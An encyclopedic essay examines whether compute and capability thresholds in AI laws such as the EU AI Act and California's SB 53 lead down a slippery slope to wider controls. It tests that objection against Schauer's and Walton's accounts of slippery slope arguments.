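# Slippery slope arguments against regulating AI development by capability or compute thresholds

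## Thresholds on AI and the form of a slippery slope argument

Large artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as those behind chatbots, get their abilities from training, a long computation that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to fit a body of data. Several laws and proposals regulate a model once the size of that computation, or the model's ability, passes a set threshold. The European Union and California have enacted such thresholds, and the leading AI companies have set their own.

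Supporters see a threshold as a way to regulate the few most powerful models and leave everyone else alone. Some critics think it measures the wrong thing or is set at the wrong level. Others could accept the threshold if they trusted it to be the last, but oppose it because they expect wider controls to follow. This second group is making a slippery slope argument, which is an argument against a step on the grounds that it will cause a later, worse step or make one more likely. Philosophers and lawyers had studied such arguments for decades, in disputes over euthanasia, abortion and gun control, before anyone applied them to computing.

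### Training compute and FLOP

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100, a chip built for AI work, executes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, reaching the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 53,000 chip-weeks, or 5,300 chips running for ten weeks. Real training runs need more chips or more time, since chips seldom hold their top speed.

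The figure in a compute threshold is a total number of operations, not a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. Confusion on this point is common. ABC News' 2024 explainer *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* gave the American and European thresholds as operations per second. The difference matters because a limit on operations per second would regulate owning a machine, whereas a limit on total operations regulates one use of it. Some rules do cover machines. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had a separate reporting threshold for computing clusters, based on their capacity per second.

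Laws also differ in which computation they count. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which adapt a model after its main training run. A recital of the EU's AI Act also counts the computation used to make synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, partly because later rounds of training usually took about 1 per cent as much computation when they wrote in 2024.

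Regulators are interested in compute because it roughly predicts what a model can do. Researchers have found mathematical relations, called scaling laws, in which a model's error on unseen data falls smoothly as developers increase compute, data and model size together. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that smaller versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and that scores rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Compute is therefore a fair guide to a model's general level, but it doesn't reliably predict which particular abilities will appear or when.

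Much of the appeal of a compute threshold is that it is easy to administer. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, and at little cost. An outside party, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check the number without learning trade secrets. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also exempts universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler concede that compute is only a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. They recommend using the threshold as an initial filter to pick out models that merit a closer look, then testing those models to determine which safeguards they need. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, told ABC News that the figure was "sort of the best thing we have".

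### Compute and capability, triggers and caps

A capability threshold is a line set at what a model can do, as measured by tests or judged by experts. One example is the point at which a model can give expert-level help in making a biological weapon. Such a threshold is more closely tied to the harm that regulators want to prevent, but it is much harder to apply, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet and tests can miss an ability that users later find. Heim and Koessler reject capability tests as a first filter for this reason, but favour them later, when a regulator has to decide on safeguards.

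The EU's AI Act combines a capability threshold with a compute threshold. Under *Article 51*, in the AI Act Service Desk's consolidated text, the legal criterion is whether a model has "high impact capabilities". Compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it does, and the European Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities or impact, whatever its compute.

Capability and compute thresholds can each serve as triggers or caps. Crossing a trigger brings duties, such as reporting, testing or audits. Nobody may cross a cap. The AI Act's figure is a trigger for the duties in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. SB 53 also sets a trigger, which requires large developers to publish their own capability thresholds and the safeguards that follow. Caps are found in proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*,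 by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafts a treaty that contains one. The institute is a research group that regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival.

| Threshold | Where the line is | Kind | What crossing it brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Trigger | A presumption of systemic risk. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against cyberattack. |
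| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Trigger | The developer must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. If its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish and follow a safety framework. |
| Treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Cap | The treaty prohibits the training run. |
| A large developer's own capability level | For example, expert-level help with a biological weapon | Trigger | The developer applies the extra safeguards described in its published framework. |

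The proposed cap is a tenth of the European legal trigger and a hundredth of the Californian one. Legislators can tighten this kind of rule in several ways. They can lower the threshold to cover more models, or keep the threshold and replace a reporting requirement with a permit requirement, and later with a ban. They can also regulate chips instead of training runs. People who fear a slippery slope from today's triggers have all of these routes in mind, but few say which one they expect.

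### The objection, step by step

People often state slippery slope arguments by naming only the first step and the final disaster, leaving out the steps between them. In *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, Walton (2015) calls these compressed arguments. In full, the argument against AI thresholds runs as follows.

1. A legislature adopts a first rule, such as a duty to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Taken alone, the rule may be harmless or even useful.
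2. The first rule makes a second and wider rule likelier, such as a lower line, or a duty to seek permission where a report used to be enough.
3. The second rule leads, directly or through further rules, to an outcome that the objector expects most people to reject, such as a licence for all AI training or state control over what people run on their personal computers.
4. The legislature should therefore refuse the first rule.

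In terms that the legal scholar Frederick Schauer introduced and others have adopted, the step now proposed is the "instant case" and the later step that people fear is the "danger case". The steps fit a general pattern that Walton takes from the philosopher Nils Holtug: if someone does A, another action B "will inevitably or probably follow", B is morally undesirable, and so the person ought not to do A. Holtug adds that B normally follows through a series of steps rather than directly.

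Scher and colleagues have already seriously proposed part of the danger case in print. Their draft treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect a well-funded laboratory but is far above the computing power of a home computer. The proposal is evidence that some people want controls on hardware, but it doesn't support step 2's claim that a reporting rule would help them get those controls.

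The argument depends mainly on step 2, and a passage in SB 53 shows how hard that step is to establish. The California legislature wrote in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". An objector can fairly cite this as a sign that lawmakers already had a wider rule in mind, but they could have come to want one without SB 53. The objector needs a reason to think that passing the narrow law made the wider one more likely.

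### Inevitable or only likelier

Holtug's phrase "inevitably or probably" covers two arguments of very different strength. If A is the legislature's adoption of the first rule and B is the danger case, the strong form holds that B is certain to follow A, or P(B | A) = 1. The weak form holds only that A raises the probability of B by enough to matter, so that P(B | A) is meaningfully greater than P(B | not A).

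Both forms appear in the literature. In a 1910 logic book, Alfred Sidgwick had the objector say that a first step would leave us "logically bound" to take an absurd one later, which is close to the strong form. The summary of Walton (1992) likewise defines the argument by a first step with "inextricable consequences", though the book's own position seems to have been milder. In a review, Peña (1993) took the book's main contention to be that disaster is a quite possible but not unavoidable result of the first step, so the argument serves as a warning and shifts the burden of proof.

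Volokh (2003), a law professor, built his whole account in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* on the weak form. He speaks of a slippery slope wherever a first decision, perhaps an attractive one, has the effect of "materially increasing the probability that others" will take a second decision that a supporter of the first would reject. His main example is gun registration. A voter may think registration sensible and still fear confiscation. Police can use a register to find out which houses to search, which makes confiscation easier, so some people who once thought it too difficult may come to support it, even though logic does not require them to. Because the definition concerns what "others" will do, the voter need not doubt his own future judgement. He may see a good distinction between registering guns and seizing them, but doubt that other voters and legislators will respect it.

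A single threshold that stayed in place or was repealed is enough to refute the strong form, and President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order along with its reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. An objector may answer that the danger case will still come, through another law in a later decade. But that claim is no longer connected to the first rule, and it is hard to see what evidence could count against it.

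Such cases do not refute the weak form, just as smokers who never get cancer do not refute the claim that smoking causes it. But because the weak form claims only that a rule makes a bad outcome somewhat likelier, it leaves a gap between steps 3 and 4. The added risk is a reason against the rule, but a useful rule may be worth a small added risk, and Volokh accepts that a society often has to take the risk of a first step. To justify refusing the first rule, the objector has to say something about how much likelier it makes the danger case, how bad that case would be, and how much good the rule would do. Schauer and Walton each proposed tests for whether a particular argument supports that refusal.

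### Objecting to the threshold itself

A forecast of harm from a rule is a slippery slope argument only if the harm depends on people making a further decision. Walton illustrates this with an example from the psychologists Adam Corner, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford. Someone who opposes legal cannabis because more people would get lung disease is making an ordinary argument from bad consequences, while someone who opposes it because softer attitudes to drugs might later lead to legal heroin is making a slippery slope argument. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz raised an ordinary objection when he asked, in a podcast quoted by ABC News, what would happen if a model of 10^26 FLOP turned out to be the size needed to cure cancer. His worry is about the rule's effect on the models it covers, so it would stand even if nobody passed another law.

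The best-developed objections to compute thresholds are likewise about the threshold itself. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that none of the policies includes a justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number. She points to small models that beat much larger ones, such as Llama-3 8B, which easily outperforms Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of its parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Her general point does not depend on this example, which is a little weaker than it looks because a model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train if it learns from more data.

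*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) raises a further difficulty. Developers can now make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, so a model trained below the threshold may come to match one trained above it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) agrees that training compute no longer determines what a system can do, but keeps the threshold as a useful first screen. Heim and Koessler made a similar reply to Hooker, who they say overlooks the limited purpose of a filter.

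These criticisms of compute as a measure of risk don't settle whether the slippery slope argument is right. A reporting rule might still lead to licensing even if compute predicted risk perfectly, and a rule based on a useless measure might lead to no further regulation. The two objections also call for different remedies. Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts automatically each year to the distribution of models released, and an index of several measures in place of compute alone. Someone worried about a slippery slope may well prefer a crude fixed number, because an automatic threshold can change without a new vote.

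One way to find out which objection someone holds is to ask whether they would accept the rule if they were guaranteed that nothing further would follow. A person who still says no objects to the rule itself. Volokh's *Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes* lists the suspicion behind this question, "You Don't Really Care About the Slippery Slope", among the standard replies to slope arguments. The suspicion is sometimes correct, but the argument may be sound even if the person making it has other reasons for doing so.

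A wedge objection, named after Sidgwick's "thin edge of the wedge", is a slippery slope argument that someone uses in a policy debate to oppose a measure without showing that the measure itself is bad. It depends on the claim that the measure will lead to something worse, or make such an outcome more likely.

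## Schauer's and Walton's tests for slippery slope arguments

Frederick Schauer, a scholar of free speech law, published "Slippery Slopes" in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1985 to distinguish slippery slope arguments from several others that people confuse with them. Douglas Walton, a philosopher who studied everyday argument, later broke the slippery slope argument into premises that a critic can question one at a time. Both thought such arguments could be sound, but that many are not. Their tests can be applied to AI thresholds with little change.

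### Excess breadth and added authority

Mayo's *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates* sets out Schauer's analysis. Someone who makes a slippery slope argument concedes, at least implicitly, that the instant case is unobjectionable in itself. The danger case must be objectionable in itself, describable in different words from the instant case, and more likely to occur if the instant case is adopted.

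An argument can fail these conditions and still be a good argument of another kind. One such argument is a complaint about excess breadth, that the reason for a measure already covers cases nobody wants it to cover. Schauer's example is a ban on publishing plans for a hydrogen bomb, on the grounds that publication could endanger the public. The same reason would justify banning an article that argues against seat belts or motorcycle helmets. The critic makes no forecast, because the unwanted result follows from the reason the state has already given.

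A law requiring reports on any software "capable of assisting a serious crime" would have this fault, because it would cover search engines and chemistry programs from the day it took effect. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is hard to criticise in this way, since the number limits the rule. A capability threshold, such as the AI Act's "high impact capabilities", is easier to criticise because a regulator or a court has to decide what its words cover.

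Schauer also sets aside complaints about added authority, which concern who makes the decision. A lawyer might accept a six-person criminal jury but still object to a court approving one, because the court would be taking on the power to decide the size of juries. Similarly, someone might accept a duty to report large training runs but object to a law that lets an agency choose the reporting threshold.

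Mayo doubts that this last distinction holds. People who object to a court's ruling on six-person juries probably object because the court may later approve smaller ones. Few people mind that an official has a power unless they fear how the official will use it, so Mayo treats the complaint about authority as a special kind of slippery slope argument. This seems right for AI laws. If an agency may revise a threshold by itself, objecting that it should not have that power is nearly the same as objecting that it will use the power to lower the threshold.

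Supporters of a measure can often avoid both complaints by justifying it narrowly. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy argues that a judge who reaches a result for a narrow reason gives later judges less to extend. Legislators can do the same by defending a high threshold on the grounds that nobody can predict what the few largest training runs will produce. If they instead argue that AI can be dangerous, they will have trouble explaining why the threshold is high, because that is a reason to regulate all AI.

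Mayo adds one requirement to Schauer's list, that there be intermediate cases. A woman whose husband has repeatedly assaulted her has good reason not to return to him, but the danger she faces is a cliff because no intermediate steps lead to it. On a slope, each decision gradually damages a principle or capacity for judgement that would otherwise have stopped the next one. An objector who predicts that California will move directly from requiring transparency reports to seizing home computers is also describing a cliff.

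### Why the argument rests on facts about people

Schauer requires that the danger case be distinguishable from the instant case. If an objector can describe the two cases in different words, a legislature can use those words to draw a line between them. For example, "report any training run above 10^26 FLOP" and "obtain a licence for any training run" differ in both the size of the run and the duty imposed, and a statute can specify either. A legislature can therefore nearly always find a logical distinction. If there is none, the objection is that the rule itself is too broad.

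*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, an article on slippery slopes and rational choice, asks why, if the earlier decision is good and the later one is bad, we can't make the first and refuse the second. The answer has to be about the people who will make the later decision. They may overlook the difference between the two cases, see it and not care, or have wanted the later decision all along. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, quotes Schauer's view that these arguments all rest on an observed fact about people, "that rules alone cannot compel behavior". Schauer adds that whoever makes the argument must supply the evidence.

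The same post quotes the legal scholar Andrew Koppelman, who points out that the American federal government's taxing power would in theory allow it to tax incomes at 100 per cent, which would wreck the economy. Koppelman sees no slippery slope here because no government has an incentive to do it. By the same reasoning, an objector to AI thresholds who warns that a legislature could require a licence for every hobbyist's model has to identify someone who wants that result and could bring it about. This is easy for controls on stocks of specialised chips, because Scher and colleagues have drafted them, but much harder for controls on ordinary laptops.

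The blogger goes further than Koppelman and argues that slippery slope claims usually mistake a common cause for a causal chain. Critics of President Obama's health reform warned that a duty to buy insurance would lead to a duty to buy broccoli. The blogger replies that if both duties became law, it would be because similar motives produced them, and the broccoli law could just as well have come first. On this view, public fear of AI might produce a reporting rule this year and a licensing rule in five years, without the first contributing to the second. Defeating the reporting rule would then do nothing to prevent the licensing rule.

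This is a serious difficulty for the objector, but the blogger overstates it. Two laws can share a cause while the first also helps bring about the second. Fear of AI may explain why a legislature wants both rules, and the office that handles the reports may still make licensing cheaper to run. To tell these possibilities apart, one would compare places with similar levels of worry about AI, only some of which have adopted a threshold.

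Schauer also observed that the other side can usually construct its own slippery slope argument. Mayo notes that both sides do so in disputes over sex education in schools. On AI, a supporter of thresholds might argue that if a legislature refuses even a reporting duty, the next rule will be harder to pass, because the companies will be richer and everyone will be used to leaving them alone. The supporter might add that after several refusals, no government could restrain an AI company, even one that was plainly endangering the public. This argument has the same form as the objector's and, as it stands, about as much evidence.

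*Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* argues that slippery slope arguments rely on people being imperfect at making distinctions and acting on them. But people are also imperfect at distinguishing good slippery slope arguments from bad ones, so one can construct a slippery slope argument for never using slippery slope arguments. Few readers will accept that conclusion, though it does show that a general remark about human weakness, such as "politicians never know where to stop", can't establish that a particular slope is slippery.

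### From 10^26 FLOP down to a laptop

So far the argument has been about what people will do. Some objectors claim instead that logic alone requires lowering the threshold. If the law regulates a training run of 10^26 FLOP, they ask, why not one of 9.9 × 10^25, only 1 per cent smaller? The full argument is as follows.

1. The law should regulate a training run of 10^26 FLOP.
2. If the law should regulate a run of some size, it should also regulate a run 1 per cent smaller, because 1 per cent cannot make the difference between a dangerous model and a safe one.
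3. The law should therefore regulate a run of 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and so one of 9.8 × 10^25, and so on.
4. Eventually the law should regulate a program that someone trains on a laptop.

After n steps, the size of the run is 10^26 × 0.99^n operations. It falls below the European threshold of 10^25 at step 230, below the treaty cap of 10^24 at step 459, and below 10^17 at step 2,062. A laptop that performs 10^12 operations per second completes about 10^17 in 28 hours.

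Philosophers call this pattern the sorites, or the paradox of the heap, traditionally attributed to the ancient Greek logician Eubulides. Taking one grain of sand from a heap leaves a heap, so removing grains one at a time should leave a heap even when a single grain remains, yet nobody accepts that conclusion. *Slippery Slope Arguments*, a survey article for *Philosophy Compass*, reports wide agreement that slippery slope arguments built on this pattern fail.

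The fault lies in premise 2. A difference of 1 per cent may never matter alone, but 2,062 such differences multiply to a factor of a billion, which matters a great deal. The premise also works in the other direction. "If a run should be regulated, so should the next smaller run" is logically equivalent to "if a run should be left unregulated, so should the next larger run". Someone who starts by believing that the law should leave laptops alone can therefore take the same 2,062 steps upwards to conclude that it should also leave 10^26 FLOP alone, and continue to 10^30. Anyone who thinks that the largest runs need regulation and that laptops do not has to reject premise 2, whatever they think about the cases in between.

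A threshold of 10^26 can be reasonable even if no one can say why the line should fall exactly there. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a line can be reasonable to draw without being the only reasonable one. *Living on a Slippery Slope* cites both Williams and Schauer for the view that one can meet a logical slope simply by drawing a line. The survey gives the example of speed limits. A limit of 28 or 32 miles per hour might save as many lives as one of 30, but this does not matter as long as the limit is roughly right. A town that wants a limit has to choose some number, even if others would work as well.

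The comparison has its own limit, because 28 and 32 are each within 7 per cent of 30, whereas the European and Californian thresholds differ by a factor of ten. Williams's reply answers "why not 9.9 × 10^25?" but not "why not 10^25?", since a tenfold change alters which companies and how many models the rule covers. Hooker's complaint that no policy justifies its choice of number is therefore weak against the exact figure but considerably stronger against the order of magnitude.

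### What survives of the logical version

One surviving form of the argument relies on reasons instead of small steps. The survey gives the example of John Keown's case against euthanasia. Keown argues that a doctor who agrees to end a patient's life at the patient's request has already judged that the patient would be better off dead, and that this judgement would equally justify killing patients who are unable to consent. Whether the argument works depends on whether the two cases share the relevant feature.

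An objector can make an argument of this kind about AI. If the reason for regulating a training run of 10^26 FLOP is that the resulting model might help someone build a biological weapon, the same reason applies to any smaller model that could do so. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that such models may appear. But a supporter of thresholds can accept that dangerous small models should be regulated when they exist. The survey notes that arguments of this form can be used to support the second measure as well as to oppose the first. Some writers on human enhancement, for example, argue that since schools already try to improve pupils' thinking with better teaching and smaller classes, there is no good reason to forbid methods that act on the brain directly. Showing that two measures rest on the same principle will therefore turn people against the first only if they already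 firmly oppose the second.

The other kind of slippery slope argument that survives is psychological. *Living on a Slippery Slope* and the survey both recognise that people may slide down a series of small steps even though logic does not require it. Williams borrowed an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. The forger Han van Meegeren sold increasingly incompetent paintings as Vermeers. Experts accepted them because they compared each new one with a group of supposed Vermeers that already included his earlier forgeries. They saw how bad the later ones were only when they removed all the forgeries from the group.

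A legislature could treat a compute threshold the same way, comparing each new figure with the last one rather than the first. Ten halvings would take a threshold from 10^26 FLOP to just under 10^23. Each halving might look modest, although few legislators would have voted for a thousandfold cut all at once.

Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, the psychologists whose cannabis example Walton used, have tested whether people's categories shift like this. In one of their experiments, according to the survey, participants judged whether a region deserved the status of an area of outstanding natural beauty, based on how many wild animal species lived there. The experimenters then told participants who had rejected a region that another with a similar number of species had received the status, and a significant number of them changed their minds about the region they had rejected.

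The experimenters conceded that moral decisions differ from this task, because moral cases do not come with a number that measures how similar they are. This difference matters less for compute thresholds, which do come with such a number. The experiment still differs from lawmaking, because its participants had only one figure to go on and nothing at stake, whereas a company whose models fall just below a threshold has a strong incentive to tell legislators how its case differs.

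In a further experiment, Corner and colleagues found that people were more convinced by a slippery slope argument when its starting point and endpoint seemed alike. But the more alike two measures are, the more likely it is that the first already has the second's flaws. Someone who sees hardly any difference between reporting a training run and asking permission for it probably dislikes the reporting duty too, and according to the survey, intellectual honesty requires them to say so.

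### Walton's four types

In his 1992 book, Walton sorted slippery slope arguments by what moves people from one step to the next. In the sorites type, it is vagueness, as in the argument that regulating training runs at 10^26 FLOP leads to regulating laptops. In the causal type, each step causes the next. For example, a duty to report training runs might create an office with staff and records, the office might make a licence easy to administer, and the legislature might then adopt one.

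The precedent type begins when someone asks for an exception to a rule. If a court grants it, each new applicant argues that his case is similar, until the rule is worthless or the results are intolerable. Walton's example is *Texas v. Johnson*, the 1989 Supreme Court case about a man who burned an American flag at a political demonstration. Justice William Brennan asked whether a government that could forbid burning the American flag could also forbid burning state flags, copies of the presidential seal or the Constitution. He wrote that judges would have to consult their own political preferences to decide which symbols were special enough, and impose those preferences on everyone else.

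Walton identifies four forces in that case: the binding effect of precedent, the pressure on judges to be consistent, the openness of terms such as "free speech", and the practice of treating similar cases alike. With AI thresholds, precedent could easily lead to less regulation. If a regulator exempted a university's very large training run because it served medical research, a charity and then a drug company could ask for the same treatment. Supporters of thresholds therefore have as much reason as opponents to worry about this type of slippery slope.

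The full type combines the other three, and a changing climate of public opinion pushes the sequence along. Most fears about AI thresholds are of this type. They involve a threshold with no natural stopping place, an agency that gains experience, and a public that gets used to government oversight of computing.

### Walton's basic scheme, premise by premise

Corner and colleagues complained that this classification did not identify what all slippery slope arguments have in common, and the legal scholar Eric Lode had denied that they share a single form. Walton responded in 2015 with a basic scheme of six premises and a conclusion. In his example, a fellow student offers Alice a free sample of heroin at a party, and her father, Bob, advises her to refuse. The table applies each premise to Alice's case and gives the question it raises about an AI threshold.

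| Premise | Alice's case | Question about an AI threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Initial: someone is considering a first action. | Alice is considering whether to try heroin. | Which rule is the legislature considering, with what number and what duty? |
| Sequential: the first action would lead to a second, and so on through a series. | The pleasure would lead her to take it again. | What steps lie between this rule and the feared one, and who would take each of them? |
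| Indeterminacy: the series contains a grey zone whose beginning and end nobody can locate. | Some people become addicted quickly and others slowly. | Which changes would pass for routine adjustments while committing the legislature to more? |
| Control: the person can stop until some point in the grey zone. | At first she could stop whenever she liked. | Which votes, reviews or court cases would allow people to halt the process? |
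| Loss of control: after that point the person has to continue. | Withdrawal symptoms would make stopping very hard. | What would make a later legislature unable or unwilling to refuse the next step? |
| Catastrophic outcome: the series ends in disaster. | She could lose her health, her family or her life. | Would people who now favour the threshold agree that the final rule is a disaster? |

The conclusion is that the person should not take the first step. Walton also describes drivers, forces that make each further step harder to resist. In Alice's case, they are the immediate pleasure and, later, the body's dependence on the drug. Walton treats drivers as additional premises that support the main ones. He lists precedent, public acceptance and vagueness among the drivers in public debates.

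Walton applied the scheme to a dispute from 2015, when Britain became the first country to allow the creation of babies with genetic material from three people to prevent some inherited diseases. Opponents called it the first step on the road to "designer babies". *The Economist* replied that approving one procedure does not mean automatically approving others. Walton thought neither side unreasonable, but he judged that the opponents' argument failed as stated because they gave only a first step and a final outcome. The argument that a reporting duty will lead to licences for laptops fails for the same reason unless someone supplies the steps in between.

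Walton's critical questions are standard ways to probe an argument for gaps. For a slippery slope argument, one of the most important is whether drawing a bright line through the grey zone could stop the slide. He thinks a critic may ask this before knowing where the line should go, since courts often find workable lines by testing a rule case by case. He adds that some proposed lines work badly, for example because nobody can enforce them.

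A compute threshold is already a bright line in this sense, because 10^26 is an exact boundary, which terms like "rich" and "bald" lack. What to count is still somewhat vague, since laws differ on whether to include fine-tuning or the computation used to make synthetic data, but two experts who agree on the counting method will usually agree on which side of the line a model falls. The grey zone is in the choice of number, because no technical fact makes 10^26 the right place to stop. A capability threshold has a second grey zone, since testers may disagree about whether a model gives "expert-level" help at all.

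The loss of control premise is the hardest to establish for legislation. Walton considers an agent who answers the warning by promising to stop before the grey zone. His reply depends on the agent not knowing at what point they will lose control. This reply works well for Alice, who might become addicted without noticing, but less well for a legislature, which cannot become addicted and has to hold a new vote before it can lower a threshold fixed in a statute. American presidents can revoke an executive order even more easily, as happened with the 2023 order.

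An objector therefore does better to claim that each step makes the next one harder to refuse, rather than impossible. Walton's account allows for this weaker claim, since he admits in a footnote that even the heroin sequence is not inevitable, because medical help sometimes works. The claim is more plausible where an agency can lower the threshold without a vote, or where companies that have already paid to comply want their smaller rivals to bear the same cost.

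### Hinton's criticism and van der Burg's view of institutions

Martin Hinton, another scholar of argumentation, has criticised Walton's scheme for missing what is distinctive about slippery slopes. The heroin example gives his criticism some support. Alice loses control because of a chemical dependence, which would harm her even if her views about drugs never changed. A legislature slides from reporting to licensing by making decisions, and the objector complains that those decisions will be bad. Mayo's account fits the political case better, because its central idea is that the first step corrupts the judgement of the people who make the later decisions. Corner and colleagues likewise define the slippery slope argument partly by the belief that the first step will lead people to re-evaluate the outcome they now reject.

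That idea raises a puzzle, which the survey attributes to the philosopher Govert den Hartogh. If people can see today that a reporting duty is acceptable and a ban on private training is not, why should they expect to lose the ability to tell them apart? The usual answer in public debates, as in Volokh's example of gun registration, is that different people will make the later decision. The legislators of 2036 will have got used to the reporting duty and may regard it as the natural starting point.

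The legal philosopher Wibren van der Burg held that slippery slopes matter most in institutional settings such as law. The clearest reason is precedent. According to the survey, which cites him among others, a court decides a new case by its similarity to an earlier one, and the new decision then becomes a precedent itself, so a line of cases can go much further than the first judges intended. A family decision, such as a grandparent giving one grandchild an expensive present, may create expectations but sets no legal precedent. Courts also have to give reasons, as Mayo notes, and every later litigant can use the reasons they publish.

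If van der Burg is right, the legal version of the slippery slope argument is more credible against capability criteria and powers of designation than against a number in a statute, although most objectors attack the number. Legislatures don't have to follow precedent, so a parliament that has chosen 10^26 FLOP is under no legal pressure to choose 10^25 later. Regulators and courts are under more pressure when they interpret a general term. If the European Commission designated one model below the compute threshold because of its "high impact capabilities", that model's provider could fairly demand that the Commission treat similar models the same way.

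### The evidence an objector needs

Taken together, these tests require someone who opposes an AI threshold as the start of a slippery slope to supply the following.

1. A danger case specific enough to write into a bill. "A licence for every training run above 10^23 FLOP" will do, and "total control of computing" will not.
2. The intermediate steps, with the body that would take each one, such as a legislature, an agency or a court.
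3. People or organisations that want the danger case and have some prospect of getting it. That a government has the legal power to impose it is no evidence that it will.
4. A driver for each step, such as cheaper enforcement, precedent or public habituation, with evidence that the same driver has widened comparable rules before.
5. Evidence that the first rule itself contributes to the later ones. This means ruling out a common cause, for instance by comparing places that were equally worried about AI and did or did not adopt a threshold.
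6. An account of why later decision-makers would not stop at a line they could easily draw, and why it would be hard for them to go back.
7. Reasons to think the later decision would be a mistake. If Britain introduced voluntary identity cards and later made them compulsory because they had proved effective against security threats, some people would call that a slide and others would say that the country had learned something. An objector has to show why a wider AI rule would be the first of these.
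8. A reason to think this slope steeper than the one on the other side, where refusing the first rule makes every later rule harder to pass.

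## The case that thresholds lead to wider controls

Few people who warn of wider AI controls have argued in the detail that Schauer and Walton ask for. Some are not making a slippery slope argument at all, because the plan they oppose already contains the controls they fear. But their warnings show which outcomes worry them, and Volokh's account of how one law makes another more likely can fill in many of the missing steps.

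### What the objectors fear

In 2024 California's legislature debated Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. The governor later vetoed it. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had said that startups had nothing to fear because the bill exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, wrote to him that the bill's threshold was "arbitrary and shifting". The firm said that many startups had already raised more than $100 million to pay for training, and that the bill would cover more of them over time.

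Part of this complaint is that a fixed threshold would cover more and more models, because developers were using about four times as much training compute each year. The firm counted at least three models above 3 × 10^25 operations, up from none sixteen months earlier. That count is a poor measure of the bill's reach, because the bill applied the figure only to compute used to fine-tune a model it already covered, while the three models had passed it over their whole training. Coverage would widen this way without any further decision, so this part of the complaint is an objection to the threshold itself, and a legislature could meet it by raising the number.

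Andreessen Horowitz's slippery slope argument is about the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that could have changed the bill's thresholds starting in January 2027. The firm complained that the bill put no limits on this power and offered no guarantee that the office would restrain itself. This warning is better than most because the firm identified the body that would take the next step and the power it would use. But the firm gave no reason why the office would want to regulate startups, and the office could have used the same power to raise the thresholds.

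Adam Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the free-market R Street Institute, mostly objects to far-reaching plans directly, rather than arguing that a reporting rule might lead to them. He defends "permissionless innovation", the view that people should be free to develop a technology without first satisfying a regulator. Requiring approval in advance, he argues, deprives society of new products and of what people would learn through trial and error. He therefore opposes proposals to make developers seek approval for models above a certain size. He also opposes worldwide surveillance, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom has discussed as a way to stop people using new technologies for mass destruction.

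Thierer came closer to a slippery slope argument that September on the Technology Liberation Front blog, where he worried that AI policy might "devolve into an all-out war on computation". He thought officials were about to exchange a hypothetical danger from AI for a real one, authoritarian control over computing and science. "Devolve" suggests that one measure leads to the next, but growing public alarm could also produce a series of increasingly harsh proposals.

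Thierer's study also gives a reason to doubt the slippery slope. He expects governments to ignore calls to restrict their computing power because they are spending so much to increase it. Britain, for example, had announced £900 million for AI computing, including a supercomputer able to run large models. If he is right, a reporting rule is unlikely to lead to worldwide control of computing. He can still fear the attempt, since a government may do a good deal of damage pursuing control it never achieves.

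In *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms* (2023), the computer scientist Julian Togelius points out that researchers have often reached the same ability by quite different methods. He argues that if a law restricted models with more than a certain number of parameters, developers would turn to other methods, and any AI method can in principle run on personal devices. To make the rule work, a government would have to monitor what people do on their own computers, under an "ever-evolving definition" of advanced AI, which Togelius calls "not so much a slippery slope as an abyss".

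Togelius is right that his argument isn't a slippery slope as it stands. It is a claim about what an effective rule would require, and a legislature might accept a partly effective one, as legislatures do with speed limits. To predict surveillance, he needs the further premise that lawmakers who see their rule fail will extend it instead of repealing it or tolerating the failure.

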